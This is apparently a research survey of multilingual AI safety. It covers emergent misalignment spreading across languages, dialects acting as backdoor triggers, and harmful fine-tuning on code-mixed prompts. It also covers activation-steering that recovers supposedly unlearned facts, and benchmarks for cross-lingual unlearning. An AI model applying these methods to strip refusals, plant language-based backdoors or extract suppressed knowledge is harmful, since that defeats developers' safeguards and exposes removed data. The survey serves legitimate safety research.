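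A stronger test would remove the direction found in English and check whether misbehaviour stops in Hausa. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a similar test across training runs, in which removing a direction taken from one misaligned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced misbehaviour in others trained on different data. But a minimal LoRA adapter could also cause misalignment through a direction almost perpendicular to the first (cosine 0.04). So even if removing one direction reduced misbehaviour in several languages, other directions could also be involved.

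Misalignment can also spread unevenly within a single language. *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* reports a preliminary experiment in which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, after training on bad medical advice in standard American English, behaved better on average when requests were in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Another experiment mixed good behaviour in standard English with bad behaviour in AAVE, and the paper concludes that a dialect can serve as a backdoor trigger. This makes it more plausible that training on harmful English examples mixed with Bengali refusals could produce a model that complies in English and refuses in Bengali.

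### Prompts that mix languages

Many people switch between languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, published in May 2026, reports how Tiny Aya responded to harmful code-mixed prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning. A volunteer team generated the prompts in mixed English and Hindi and mixed English and Romanian, based on recent news, and had native or near-native speakers check them.

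In many answers, the model neither refused nor complied. It might answer in the wrong language, treat the prompt as a translation exercise or produce incoherent text. The team labelled all such answers "confused", a broader category than language confusion. After English fine-tuning, about 44 to 45% of answers were confused.

The original model had already given confused answers to around 30% of the prompts. It refused 66%, so a test that counts every answer as either safe or unsafe would have rated it 96% safe. This is another case of a model looking safe because it failed to understand the prompts. Cohere Labs doesn't claim that the confused answers are unsafe, and can't yet predict whether a model that understood these prompts better would refuse them or comply.

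The post attributes the confusion to the model's multilingual architecture because it was present before fine-tuning. The architecture may explain the 30% rate before fine-tuning, but the higher rate afterwards suggests that fine-tuning added to the confusion. The post gives no rate for prompts in a single language, so it's unclear how much of the confusion came from mixing languages.

Training strength had a large effect, as in the Hawkins experiment. With a LoRA scale of 32, the share of harmful answers rose sharply after about 50 training examples, while with a scale of 2 it stayed much lower. The team suspects that mixed prompts produce activations outside the region where the model's refusal signal is reliable. So far, this explanation rests on earlier research and an experiment with a single prompt, and the team says it needs replication.

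### Filtering the training data

If some ordinary examples weaken refusals more than others, a developer could remove them before training. An existing method, LARF, looks for them with the activations of one layer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, argue that one layer is not enough for a multilingual model and propose MMSafe, which uses several. (This is a different team from the one behind WMDP.)

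To find the relevant layers, they made the output of one layer at a time 20% stronger or 20% weaker and counted the model's refusals of 2,000 harmful prompts in each of 18 languages. If $C_+$ and $C_-$ are the numbers of refusals with the stronger and the weaker layer, the layer's sensitivity is

$$S = |C_+ - C_-|$$

If a model refuses 1,500 times when a layer is strengthened and 1,100 times when it is weakened, that layer scores 400. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 scored highly in most languages, but Japanese and Korean also had peaks at layers 12 to 14, and Dutch at layers 18, 19 and 29. Scores varied more between languages in the two Qwen3 models. These differences fit other evidence that languages share only part of their refusal mechanism. But the researchers detected refusals by looking for standard phrases in the first 32 tokens, so a layer might also score highly because weakening it damages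 the model's ability to write that language.

MMSafe uses the layer with the highest total sensitivity across languages and the two next most sensitive layers for the language of each example. At each chosen layer, Li and colleagues averaged the activations for known safe answers and for known unsafe ones. An example's score is its cosine similarity to the unsafe average minus its similarity to the safe one:

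$$s_l(x) = \cos(h_l(x), c_l^{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(h_l(x), c_l^{\text{safe}})$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the average activation over the example's answer at layer $l$ and the two $c$s are the reference averages. If the similarities are 0.7 and 0.5, the score is 0.2. MMSafe adds the shared layer's score to the average of the other two, and the developer trains on the examples with the lowest totals.

Li and colleagues selected the lowest-scoring 20% of two collections, each with more than 200,000 examples. One was the Aya Dataset, which has ordinary instructions in 65 languages, and the other was the part of an Nvidia safety dataset labelled as safe. They fine-tuned four models on the selected examples and counted harmful answers on three multilingual benchmarks. With a random 20% of the data set at 100, the average numbers of harmful answers were:

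| Model | LARF, one layer | MMSafe, several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.5 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.9 | 41.1 |

On average, MMSafe produced 61% fewer harmful answers than random selection, and it beat LARF on three of the four models. Most of the benefit over random selection came from filtering itself, with a smaller gain from using more layers. Averaging the published ratios for each dataset gives a reduction of about 82% on the safety dataset but only 39% on the Aya Dataset, which is closer to what a developer would use to improve a model's language skills.

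In all four models, training on the highest-scoring fifth of the Aya Dataset led to substantially more harmful answers than training on the lowest-scoring fifth, so the score identifies riskier examples. Many of these examples, such as fiction about crime or disasters, were not harmful in themselves. A developer who removed these examples would lose some useful training data if the model needed to handle such material.

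Models trained on the selected data kept nearly all of their ability in mathematics and programming, and most improved slightly on multilingual tests. But the paper compares these scores with those of the original models, not models trained on the full dataset, so it doesn't show how discarding 80% of the data affected performance.

The safety comparison uses random selection as its baseline and gives no harmful-answer counts for the models before fine-tuning, so a 61% reduction could still leave a model less safe than it was at the start. The main results for Llama-3.1-8B with MMSafe on the Aya Dataset add up to 2,946 harmful answers, but a later table appears to give 3,746 for the same setting. If the higher figure is correct, MMSafe did clearly worse than LARF there.

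The evaluation relied mainly on Llama Guard 3. Li and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 4,800 translated answers and found similar totals for each model, such as 532 and 528 unsafe answers for Qwen3-8B. Similar totals don't show that the judgements agreed on individual answers or were equally accurate in every language.

MMSafe is also least developed for the languages with the least text. For languages outside the 18, which include most of the 65 in the Aya Dataset, it uses only the shared layer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reference examples may introduce bias in such languages, and that an attacker who knows about the filter might get around it. A user who wants to remove refusals from an open model can leave the filter out.

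Filtering by content may also miss the problem that Hawkins and colleagues identified. They had excluded safety-related content from their 1,000 examples, yet fine-tuning on translations of the same examples changed refusal rates by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. Li and colleagues trained on many languages at once, so their results don't show whether MMSafe would reduce these differences between languages.

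## Evidence that unlearned facts are suppressed (June 2026)

To tell erasure from suppression, one first needs a strict definition of erasure. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give one. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether an invented author was born in 1956 or 1957. If $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after learning it and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the fact is erased only if

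$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, had the author been born in the other year, the unlearned weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation in training.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the evidence has to be indirect. To look for it, Xiang and colleagues (ICML 2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B about the TOFU authors in one or more of five languages, then made the models unlearn 1% of the authors (two authors, 40 questions). For Qwen, they repeated each unlearning run with five different draws of authors.

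### Which languages lost the facts

The table shows Qwen's results when it had learned the facts in only one language and answered questions in that same language. The last five columns give the change in its score, out of 100, after unlearning in each language.

| Learned and asked in | Before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
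| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning facts in the language they were learned in removed nearly all the correct answers. Unlearning in another language usually did little, but unlearning in English lowered the score by 55 points on facts learned in Turkish and by 41 on those learned in German. The loss in Turkish was specific to the two authors. The Turkish score fell by only 2 points on the other 198, so the model hadn't become worse at Turkish or begun to decline every question.

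The table leaves out questions in any language other than the learning language, because Qwen scored only 4 to 16 on them before unlearning and so had little to forget. This floor effect applies to 100 of the 125 changes in the paper's main table.

When Qwen scored low, it had often retrieved the fact but could not express it in the language of the question. When Xiang and colleagues asked in German about facts learned in English, telling the model to answer in English raised its score by 61 points. For facts learned in Turkish and asked about in English, telling it to answer in Turkish added 33 points.

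This helps explain why unlearning in English more than halved the Turkish score of a model that could barely answer in English, the oddest result in the table. The model could evidently use English questions to retrieve facts it had learned in Turkish, so training on those questions could interfere with its Turkish answers. Across the 20 language pairs, forgetting tended to transfer more strongly when switching the answer language produced a larger gain. The correlation was 0.50, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

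### Without the floor

Teaching Qwen the facts in all five languages removes the floor effect, since it then scores at least 92 in each. After unlearning in one language, the changes were:

| Unlearned in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −88 | −8 | −45 | −19 | −49 |
| Chinese | −11 | −90 | −13 | −18 | −13 |
| German | −39 | −8 | −84 | −21 | −28 |
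| Russian | −13 | −7 | −13 | −85 | −11 |
| Turkish | −32 | −5 | −30 | −11 | −87 |

Among English, German and Turkish, which share the Latin alphabet, unlearning in one language lowered scores in another by an average of 37 points. In pairs that included Chinese or Russian, the average was 12. Unlearning in English affected Turkish, which is unrelated to it, about as much as it affected German, so script seems to matter more than family here, although Xiang and colleagues say that transfer is strongest between languages that share both. Their claim that forgetting spreads best from the languages with the most pretraining text, English and Chinese, holds for English but not for Chinese. Unlearning in Chinese affected the other languages less than unlearning in German or Turkish did.

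The paper doesn't test one mundane explanation for the script effect. The model may have learned to decline when a question contained an author's name in Latin letters, which would be rather shallow suppression. The name looks much the same in English, German and Turkish, but a Russian or Chinese translation would normally transliterate it. This explanation would also fit Lizzo and Heck's finding that forgetting reached Hindi and Chinese more easily in the Latin alphabet. Keeping the names in Latin letters in the Russian questions would be an easy test.

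Unlearning in three of the five languages at once lowered scores in the two remaining languages by 58 to 84 points. Perhaps a general rule ("don't answer questions about this author") becomes easier to learn than three separate ones, as seemed to happen with backdoors planted in two languages. But unlearning in three languages also used three times as many examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples.

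### Gemma and the other objectives

Gemma carried facts between languages much better than Qwen did. After learning them only in English, it scored 86 in German and 47 in Russian, and unlearning in English reduced those scores to 13 and 7. When Gemma had learned the facts in all five languages, the same unlearning reduced its German score from 97 to 27 and its Russian score from 97 to 58. The Russian answers therefore mostly survived when the model had also learned the facts in Russian, but not when it had learned them only in English. Lu and Koehn's experiment with false news was consistent with this. However, these are single runs, and some of the other Gemma results are erratic. For example, unlearning in German raised one Chinese score from 12 to 32.

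The results above come from preference training towards "I don't know". Xiang and colleagues also tried gradient ascent and NPO on Gemma, again with one run each. For facts learned and unlearned in English, the German score fell by 68 points with gradient ascent, 73 with NPO and 73 with preference training.

The paper describes the pattern as broadly consistent across methods, which overstates how well gradient ascent fits it. For facts learned in Chinese, gradient ascent in English lowered the Chinese score by 79 points, compared with 40 for gradient ascent in Chinese. That looks more like general damage than forgetting that follows the relations between languages. Scores on the other authors would help to distinguish the two, but the paper gives these only for Qwen after preference training.

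### What changed inside the model

To see where unlearning acts, Xiang and colleagues gave Qwen the same question before and after unlearning and compared the activations at the last token of the prompt. The two sets of activations pointed in almost the same direction through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. In the early and middle layers, the model's representations of English questions and their translations also remained about as similar as before unlearning. If the late layers turn a shared meaning into words, as in the three-stage picture, unlearning appears to act mainly on the wording of the answer.

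Chinese fits the pattern less well, because its activations before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10, and their average shift was largest between about layers 8 and 18.

High similarity in the middle layers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an activation is a vector of length 10, and one fact contributes a component of length 1 at right angles to the rest. Deleting that component completely leaves a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is

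$$\frac{\sqrt{99}}{10} \approx 0.995$$

On a graph of similarity by layer, this would look like no change, even though the fact was gone. Xiang and colleagues caution that similarity doesn't show whether a model is retrieving a fact, and they treat these results as suggestive.

Deeb and Roger showed that changing only a model's later layers can hide knowledge. They taught Llama-3-8B a set of random birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. Accuracy on the birthdays to forget dropped from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others was still 82%. Further training on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest of the forgotten ones back to 83%. This shows that the arrangement Xiang's team infers is possible, but not that ordinary unlearning produces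 it.

Xiang and colleagues also argue for suppression because the unlearned model did not return to the state of the base model, which had never been taught about the authors. But the base model is the wrong comparison, because a retain-only oracle would have learned about the other 198 authors, so its activations would presumably differ from the base model's too. Unlike *Multilingual Amnesia*, this study had no such oracle.

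*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with an oracle. For the same amount of forgetting, gradient ascent and NPO left models about twice as far from the oracle as methods designed to restore the earlier behaviour did. Gradient ascent and NPO made the unwanted answers much less likely than the oracle did and distorted behaviour on the retain set. This shows that the two methods fail to imitate real forgetting, but a distorted model may or may not still contain the facts.

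### Bringing the answers back

The strongest evidence for suppression comes from an experiment that reversed it. Xiang and colleagues made a separate copy of the taught model unlearn different authors and averaged the resulting change in its activations on English questions. They then subtracted that average change from the original unlearned model's activations while it answered questions about the authors it was supposed to have forgotten. Because the average change came from unlearning other authors, it couldn't have supplied the missing birthplaces or book titles.

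The intervention recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. The direction came from English questions but also restored answers in the other languages, though to varying degrees in Qwen. A direction taken from Chinese questions also worked, and recovery in Qwen ranged from 38% in Russian to 68% in English. Random directions of the same size had a much smaller and less consistent effect.

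*Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024) had recovered knowledge of Harry Potter in a similar way, but did worse on narrower subjects, which have fewer links between their concepts. The newer direction worked even on two invented authors, an extremely narrow subject, perhaps because it came from the effect of unlearning itself, regardless of subject.

Preference training had taught the models to say "I don't know", so reversing it is much like removing a refusal direction, and its success is not very surprising. Gradient ascent and NPO don't train models to give that reply. The best recovery in Gemma ranged from 42% in German to 81% in Chinese after gradient ascent, and from 51% in Turkish to 69% in English after NPO. These lower figures are stronger evidence of suppression than the 90% figure, because the intervention can't have worked merely by undoing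 training to say "I don't know".

It's hard to see where most of the recovered answers could have come from except the model's weights. By Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning had not erased those facts. Guessing might account for a few, since a model that stops declining to answer will start to guess, and some guesses about an author's genre or language will be right. But guessing is unlikely to explain anything close to 90%. Applying the same intervention to a retain-only oracle would measure how much it explains.

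The percentages are less reliable. Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the intervention on the same facts they were trying to recover, and they present the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract. They didn't tune the strength separately for the random directions, so the comparison with them is somewhat unfair. An attacker would also need access to the model's activations, so the risk is mainly to models with public weights.

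The result also doesn't show whether unlearning erased the other half of Qwen's knowledge or suppressed it in a way that intervening on one direction can't undo. Nor does it show that unlearning erased more in Qwen than in Gemma, because the intervention in Gemma was stronger and covered more layers, and Gemma had shared facts between languages more readily from the start. The paper doesn't establish which of these differences matters.

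Other studies have used different methods and reached similar conclusions about suppression. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restored parts of unlearned models and found that unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge without fully erasing it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most of the methods it examined leave recoverable information in the intermediate layers. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, which did use a retain-only oracle, also interprets its results as suppression of particular routes to a fact.

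### Two invented authors and knowledge from pretraining

Deeb and Roger compared facts taught through fine-tuning with facts learned in pretraining. No fact in a set could be inferred from the others. After a model had unlearned all the facts in a set, they retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model could then recall any of the held-out facts, unlearning had only hidden them.

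With pretrained facts, such as the years of historical events, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. With random birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays could reach 31% accuracy on this multiple-choice test, so those two methods probably left little to recover.

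*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar difference in models that process images as well as text. Under unlearning, their knowledge of invented identities taught through fine-tuning collapsed much faster than their knowledge of real faces.

In one respect, the use of invented authors strengthens the case for suppression. If unlearning leaves even recently taught facts recoverable, it seems unlikely to erase facts that pretraining has connected to much else. However, Xiang's team recovered a lot after gradient ascent, while Deeb and Roger recovered little after a closely related method. Differences in the models, the recovery methods and the amount to be forgotten may explain this. Xiang's team tested 40 answers, and Deeb and Roger tested 785 birthdays.

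*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that models recover well from mild unlearning, but that aggressive or repeated unlearning leaves lasting distortion. A 1% forget set probably counts as mild, so a recovery rate of 50% or 90% may not hold for a model that has to forget thousands of facts. Xiang and colleagues limit their own conclusions to simple facts and small forget sets.

The figures for transfer between languages are even harder to apply to pretraining. Xiang's team taught each fact as one question and answer per language, but in pretraining data a well-known fact appears in many wordings, often in the middle of longer texts. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that teaching facts in several paraphrases made them easier to unlearn, but that removing one fact from a longer passage was difficult. Pretraining data has both features, so it isn't clear which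 effect would be stronger, or whether either would be the same in every language.

Combining the two designs would address this more directly. A researcher could make a model unlearn pretrained facts in English, retrain it on four-fifths of them in English, and then test it on the remaining fifth in Russian.

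## Choosing the languages in which to unlearn (September 2026)

If unlearning a fact in English leaves it available in Russian, a developer can unlearn it in Russian too. Doing this for every language would take a lot of translation, and each extra language may damage the model further. A developer could instead unlearn in a few well-chosen languages and hope that the forgetting spreads to the rest. Two benchmarks from September 2026 help show how well that works. One measures what remains in the languages left out, and the other also covers requests to forget something in only one language, where spreading is a failure.

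### One scale for 174 languages and scripts

A team at Johns Hopkins University built the first benchmark, described in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, by using a language model to translate TOFU and a second English benchmark of short fiction and biographies. The new benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them low-resource, so simplified and traditional Chinese count separately. In 19 of the languages, automatic back-translation failed for more than half of the questions, so the results for the rarest languages are less certain.

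The team fine-tuned Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to produce 103 models, 81 of which learned the facts in a single language. They trained a matching retain-only oracle for each one, then produced 287 unlearned models.

Their measure starts from the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer, as in *Multilingual Amnesia*. If $p_{FT}$ is that probability after the model has learned the facts, $p_U$ after unlearning and $p_O$ in the oracle, residual access is

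$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Suppose the probability is 0.85 before unlearning, 0.25 afterwards and 0.05 in the oracle. Then $R$ is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, so a quarter of what the model gained by learning the fact is still available, and removal is 75%.

Earlier comparisons were flawed because some runs stopped well short of the oracle and others went far past it. Here the researchers used each model's first checkpoint at which unlearning had removed at least 95% of access in the language of unlearning. When they unlearned in several languages, the average had to reach 95% and each language at least 90%. Differences in the other languages should therefore reflect how far forgetting spread rather than how strongly each method was applied.

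### What remained in the other languages

For models that learned and unlearned the facts in the same single language, average removal was, in per cent:

| Method | Question and answer in the learning language | Only the question in another language | Both in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |
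| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference model. All three methods worked fairly well when only the question changed language. When the answer changed language too, RMU removed 63.5% of access on average. It removed at least 90% in only 18% of languages, and left 75.4% in the worst one. The researchers write that fewer than 20% of the alternative routes closed as fully as the trained one, but this table shows that only for RMU.

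Gradient difference appears to do best, with average removal of 110.5%, but a figure above 100% is a warning sign. It means that the correct answer has become less probable than it is for a model that never learned the fact. In the example above, a probability of 0.01 after unlearning would give 105%. A model that had simply forgotten the fact would still guess right occasionally, so training has lowered the answer's probability further than forgetting would. The average also hides incomplete removal in some languages, because excess removal in others offsets it. Almost three in ten languages still fell short of 90%.

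RMU's result fits poorly with the idea that a change to the middle layers reaches every language. RMU is the only one of the three methods that works on a chosen layer, yet its unlearning transferred least between languages. The choice of layer may explain this. The team applied RMU to the eighth layer in all three models, where activations may still depend heavily on the language of the text. The hard cases included Russian as well as low-resource languages. The unlearned knowledge stayed most accessible in Russian in 27 of the 70 RMU models compared.

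Some of these percentages are shares of small amounts. Learning a fact in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in that language, but by only 0.09 on average when the question and answer were both in another language. A language could qualify as the worst case with a gap in probability of 0.05 between the taught model and the oracle. If 75% of that gap remained after unlearning, the answer would be less than 0.04 more probable than in the oracle.

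Much more access remained when a model had learned the facts in several languages. The team taught each model the facts in sets of six languages, then used SimNPO to unlearn them in one, two or three of those languages. In an average of the published figures over three models and three sets of languages, the models kept 82% of their access in the other languages after unlearning in one language, 59% after two and 36% after three. SimNPO left about 18% when the model had learned the facts only in the language of unlearning.

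This is good evidence that forgetting spreads further when a fact has a single source, as experiments by Lu and Koehn and by Xiang's team had suggested. It also makes unusually strong unlearning a more likely cause of the wide forgetting that Shao and colleagues found after teaching facts in ten languages.

### The same question in another script

An unlearned fact can remain available even within one language if the question is written in a different script. The Johns Hopkins team tested this with Hindi, which people usually write in Devanagari but sometimes in the Latin alphabet. They kept the answers in Devanagari and changed only the script of the questions.

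One question asked which genre an invented author mainly writes in. Unlearning with questions in the Latin alphabet lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the test question was in that alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

The full experiment, which covered 318 facts and 16 runs with two model families, had results consistent with that example. When the test used the same script as the training, the log probability of the answer fell by an extra 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU. A drop of 6.05 makes an answer more than 400 times less probable. The researchers conclude that these methods suppress particular forms of a question more than its meaning.

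The Hindi result makes it more plausible that the script effect Xiang's team found arose because their models had learned to react to an author's name in Latin letters. But the whole question changed script here, not just the name, so it is still unclear which part mattered.

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) adds to the pair's earlier results for removing a subspace from the weights. After unlearning in English, Llama 3, like Aya-23, passed the forgetting test in Hindi only when the questions used the Latin alphabet. Both models also passed in English after unlearning in Latin-alphabet Hindi, but not after unlearning in Devanagari. The p-values for the two passes in English were 0.112 and 0.134, only just above the threshold of 0.1. These results come from the same experiments as Lizzo and Heck's January paper, so they aren't a replication.

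A developer still can't choose languages by script alone. In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented people in four languages, made them unlearn some of those facts in the same four, and tested them in four others. They found no general rule linking a language's script or resource level to how much was lost in it. One setting used Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai for training and LINGTEA, a method Choi and colleagues had designed for multilingual unlearning. In Gemma, the probability of the correct answer fell by 84% in the new languages with non-Latin scripts and by 40% in those with the Latin alphabet. In Qwen, it fell by 27% in the non-Latin group and 40% in the Latin group. "Non-Latin" is also a loose category, since the new languages in that group were Korean and Urdu, whose scripts resemble neither each other nor those of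 the training languages.

Hwang and colleagues also found that LINGTEA usually spread forgetting to the new languages better than general-purpose methods did, but the effect could be slight. After Gemma unlearned two of the people in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, its accuracy in the new languages fell only from 76.9% to 73.1%. It still answered 91.9% of the questions correctly in the four training languages, so the unlearning itself was weak by this measure.

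### Rewording the question

Changes of wording seem to matter less than changes of script. The Johns Hopkins team compared English paraphrases of the same question and found that the correct answer was most accessible after SimNPO when the paraphrase used a different modal verb. The model gave the answer a higher probability with these paraphrases than with another paraphrase in 68% of head-to-head comparisons, down from 78% before unlearning. For questions with rearranged clauses, the figure rose slightly, from 55% to 59%.

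Shao and colleagues trained on one wording of each question and tested three more. The rewordings changed scores on the facts to forget by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points. The rewordings rarely recovered a forgotten fact, but the models often scored below the oracle, which left little to recover.

### The cost of unlearning in every language

The simplest way to avoid gaps is to unlearn in every language in which the model learned the facts. The Johns Hopkins team tried this with their sets of six and asked another language model to judge the answers. The averages were:

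| Languages of unlearning | Answers that gave the whole fact | Gibberish answers | Loss of probability on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| The best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages left the fewest answers containing the whole fact, but produced more than five times as much gibberish as unlearning in English alone. The researchers use this to argue against unlearning in every language, but the figures only partly support them. Unlearning in three languages already produced most of the extra gibberish, and unlearning in all six harmed retained facts no more than unlearning in English alone. The best three were also chosen with hindsight, which a developer wouldn't have.

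The need for translation is the more convincing objection. A company that receives many deletion requests would have to translate each one into every language it serves and check the results, even in languages for which it may have no reliable translator. Nobody has tested how unlearning in 174 languages would affect a model.

### How COVER picks a few languages

Combining the languages that work best individually is a poor strategy. English was the best single choice in eight of the nine combinations of model and language set. But in one full run with the set of English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, the worst trio for both Aya and Qwen was English, Spanish and Chinese. The best trio was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, although Japanese was the worst single choice. Perhaps unlearning in other languages rarely causes forgetting in Japanese, which would make unlearning directly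 in Japanese more useful than its weak effect on other languages suggests.

The team's method, COVER, tries to predict good combinations without running unlearning on each one. It works as follows:

1. Give the model harmless questions in every language and record its activations at the end of each prompt.
2. Measure how similar each question is to its own translation, then subtract its similarity to the closest different question in that language. If an English question scores 0.80 with its Hindi translation and 0.65 with the closest other Hindi question, the margin is 0.15.
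3. Average these margins to get $M_{s \to t}$, which estimates how well language $s$ will carry forgetting to language $t$.
4. For each possible set $S$, find the best match for every language left out, and average the results.

The last step gives the set's coverage:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

where $T$ contains the languages left out. Because only the best match counts, adding Spanish gains little if English already covers the same languages. COVER combines this average with five related figures, such as the coverage of the worst-served language, and sets their weights using the outcomes of 180 earlier combinations. The developer then needs to translate the forget set into only the chosen languages.

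The main test used English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, with two new forget sets of 400 questions each. Mean residual access in the three languages left out was, in per cent:

| Model and forget set | Average of all 20 trios | COVER's trio | Best trio from an earlier forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, A | 39.2 | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| Aya, B | 36.6 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Qwen, A | 49.9 | 43.2 | 44.3 |
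| Qwen, B | 47.1 | 40.9 | 42.7 |
| Llama, A | 48.7 | 44.9 | 37.4 |
| Llama, B | 49.9 | 42.4 | 42.4 |

COVER reduced residual access by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average trio of languages, which is the expected result of choosing at random. The smallest reduction, for Llama on set A, was 3.8 points with a standard deviation of 6.9 across training orders, so it could easily be chance. Reusing the trio that had worked best on an earlier request did much better in that case. For Aya and Qwen, COVER chose the same languages as the simple coverage formula, so the learned weights didn't improve the choice.

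The choice of languages matters, and COVER usually chooses better than chance. But 27% to 45% of access remained in the languages left out. In a separate test of written answers, using the set that includes Japanese and Russian, about a quarter of answers across all six languages still gave the whole fact after unlearning in the languages COVER chose, compared with 27% to 29% for three arbitrary trios.

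### Translated news documents

Questions about invented authors are short and uniform, so the team also used more realistic text. They took 100 news documents with human translations in English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. They trained Aya and Qwen on the documents, then made the models unlearn some of the documents in languages that COVER had chosen.

When a prompt began at the start of a document, COVER reduced residual access by 4.6 points in Aya and 2.3 in Qwen, or 6.1% and 2.6% of the average for all possible choices. For passages from the middle of a document, the reductions were 2.0% and 0.9%. The paper doesn't report how much access remained, but these figures allow an estimate. If 4.6 points are 6.1% of Aya's average, that average was about 75%, and about 71% remained. The same calculation gives between 85% and 88% for Qwen.

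So most of the access remained in the languages left out. COVER's choice of languages also made the models' text about retained documents resemble the originals less than the average choice did, especially in Aya. A developer with real documents to remove could not rely on unlearning in three languages chosen this way to prevent access in the others.

### When forgetting should stay in one language

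All of these tests count it as a success when forgetting spreads to other languages. CLLPU, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues, also tests the opposite goal. In one part, the model should forget a fact in all ten languages. In the other, it should forget a fact in one assigned language and retain it in the other nine, for example because a legal or cultural concern is specific to one language community. Languages don't follow legal borders, and a fact that remains in nine languages has not been deleted, so Shao's team presents the second part as a stress test of whether unlearning can be confined to one language.

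They began with 80 pairs of related topics from Wikipedia, 50 for the first goal and 30 for the second, all about events after Llama 3.1's release in July 2024. From these they extracted 800 pairs of facts of the same kind, one to forget and one to keep. Translations, rewordings and control questions brought the total to 72,000 questions and answers. Language models did most of the writing and translating, and people reviewed every pair and a sample of 2,000 translations.

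For the first goal, how far forgetting spread depended on the language used for unlearning. Gradient ascent in English or Japanese reduced ROUGE-L scores to almost zero in every language, whereas gradient ascent in Arabic left an average score of 0.22 in the other languages, about the same as the oracle's 0.21.

The second goal defeated all six methods. The ROUGE-L scores for four of them were:

| Method | Fact to forget, assigned language | Same fact, other languages | Related fact, assigned language | Related fact, other languages |
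|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gradient difference | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The scores in the third column should have stayed near 0.81, but they fell to 0.18 or lower. The other two methods, variants of NPO and SimNPO, did no better. NPO and SimNPO preserved related facts in the assigned language, but scores on those facts fell by more than half in other languages, so general damage might seem to explain the spread.

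It doesn't explain the results when the assigned language was English. In that case, Shao's team also had a language model judge whether the answers were right. After NPO, the share of correct answers about the fact to forget fell from 85% to 11% in the other nine languages, while the share for related facts fell only from 79% to 74%. The forgetting that spread to other languages was therefore mostly specific to the targeted fact, at least when the assigned language was English.

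The failure is less surprising because each run used only the assigned language, both for the facts to forget and for the facts to keep. Nothing in the training data encouraged the model to keep answering in the other nine languages. The results therefore show that forgetting doesn't stay in one language by default, but training might still be able to confine it. A fairer test would add the forgotten fact to the retain set in the other nine languages.

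Testing the model on CLLPU's related facts also revealed damage that a general test missed. After gradient ascent for the second goal, the model had lost most of the related facts but still scored 78.7% on a multilingual reading test, compared with 80.9% originally.

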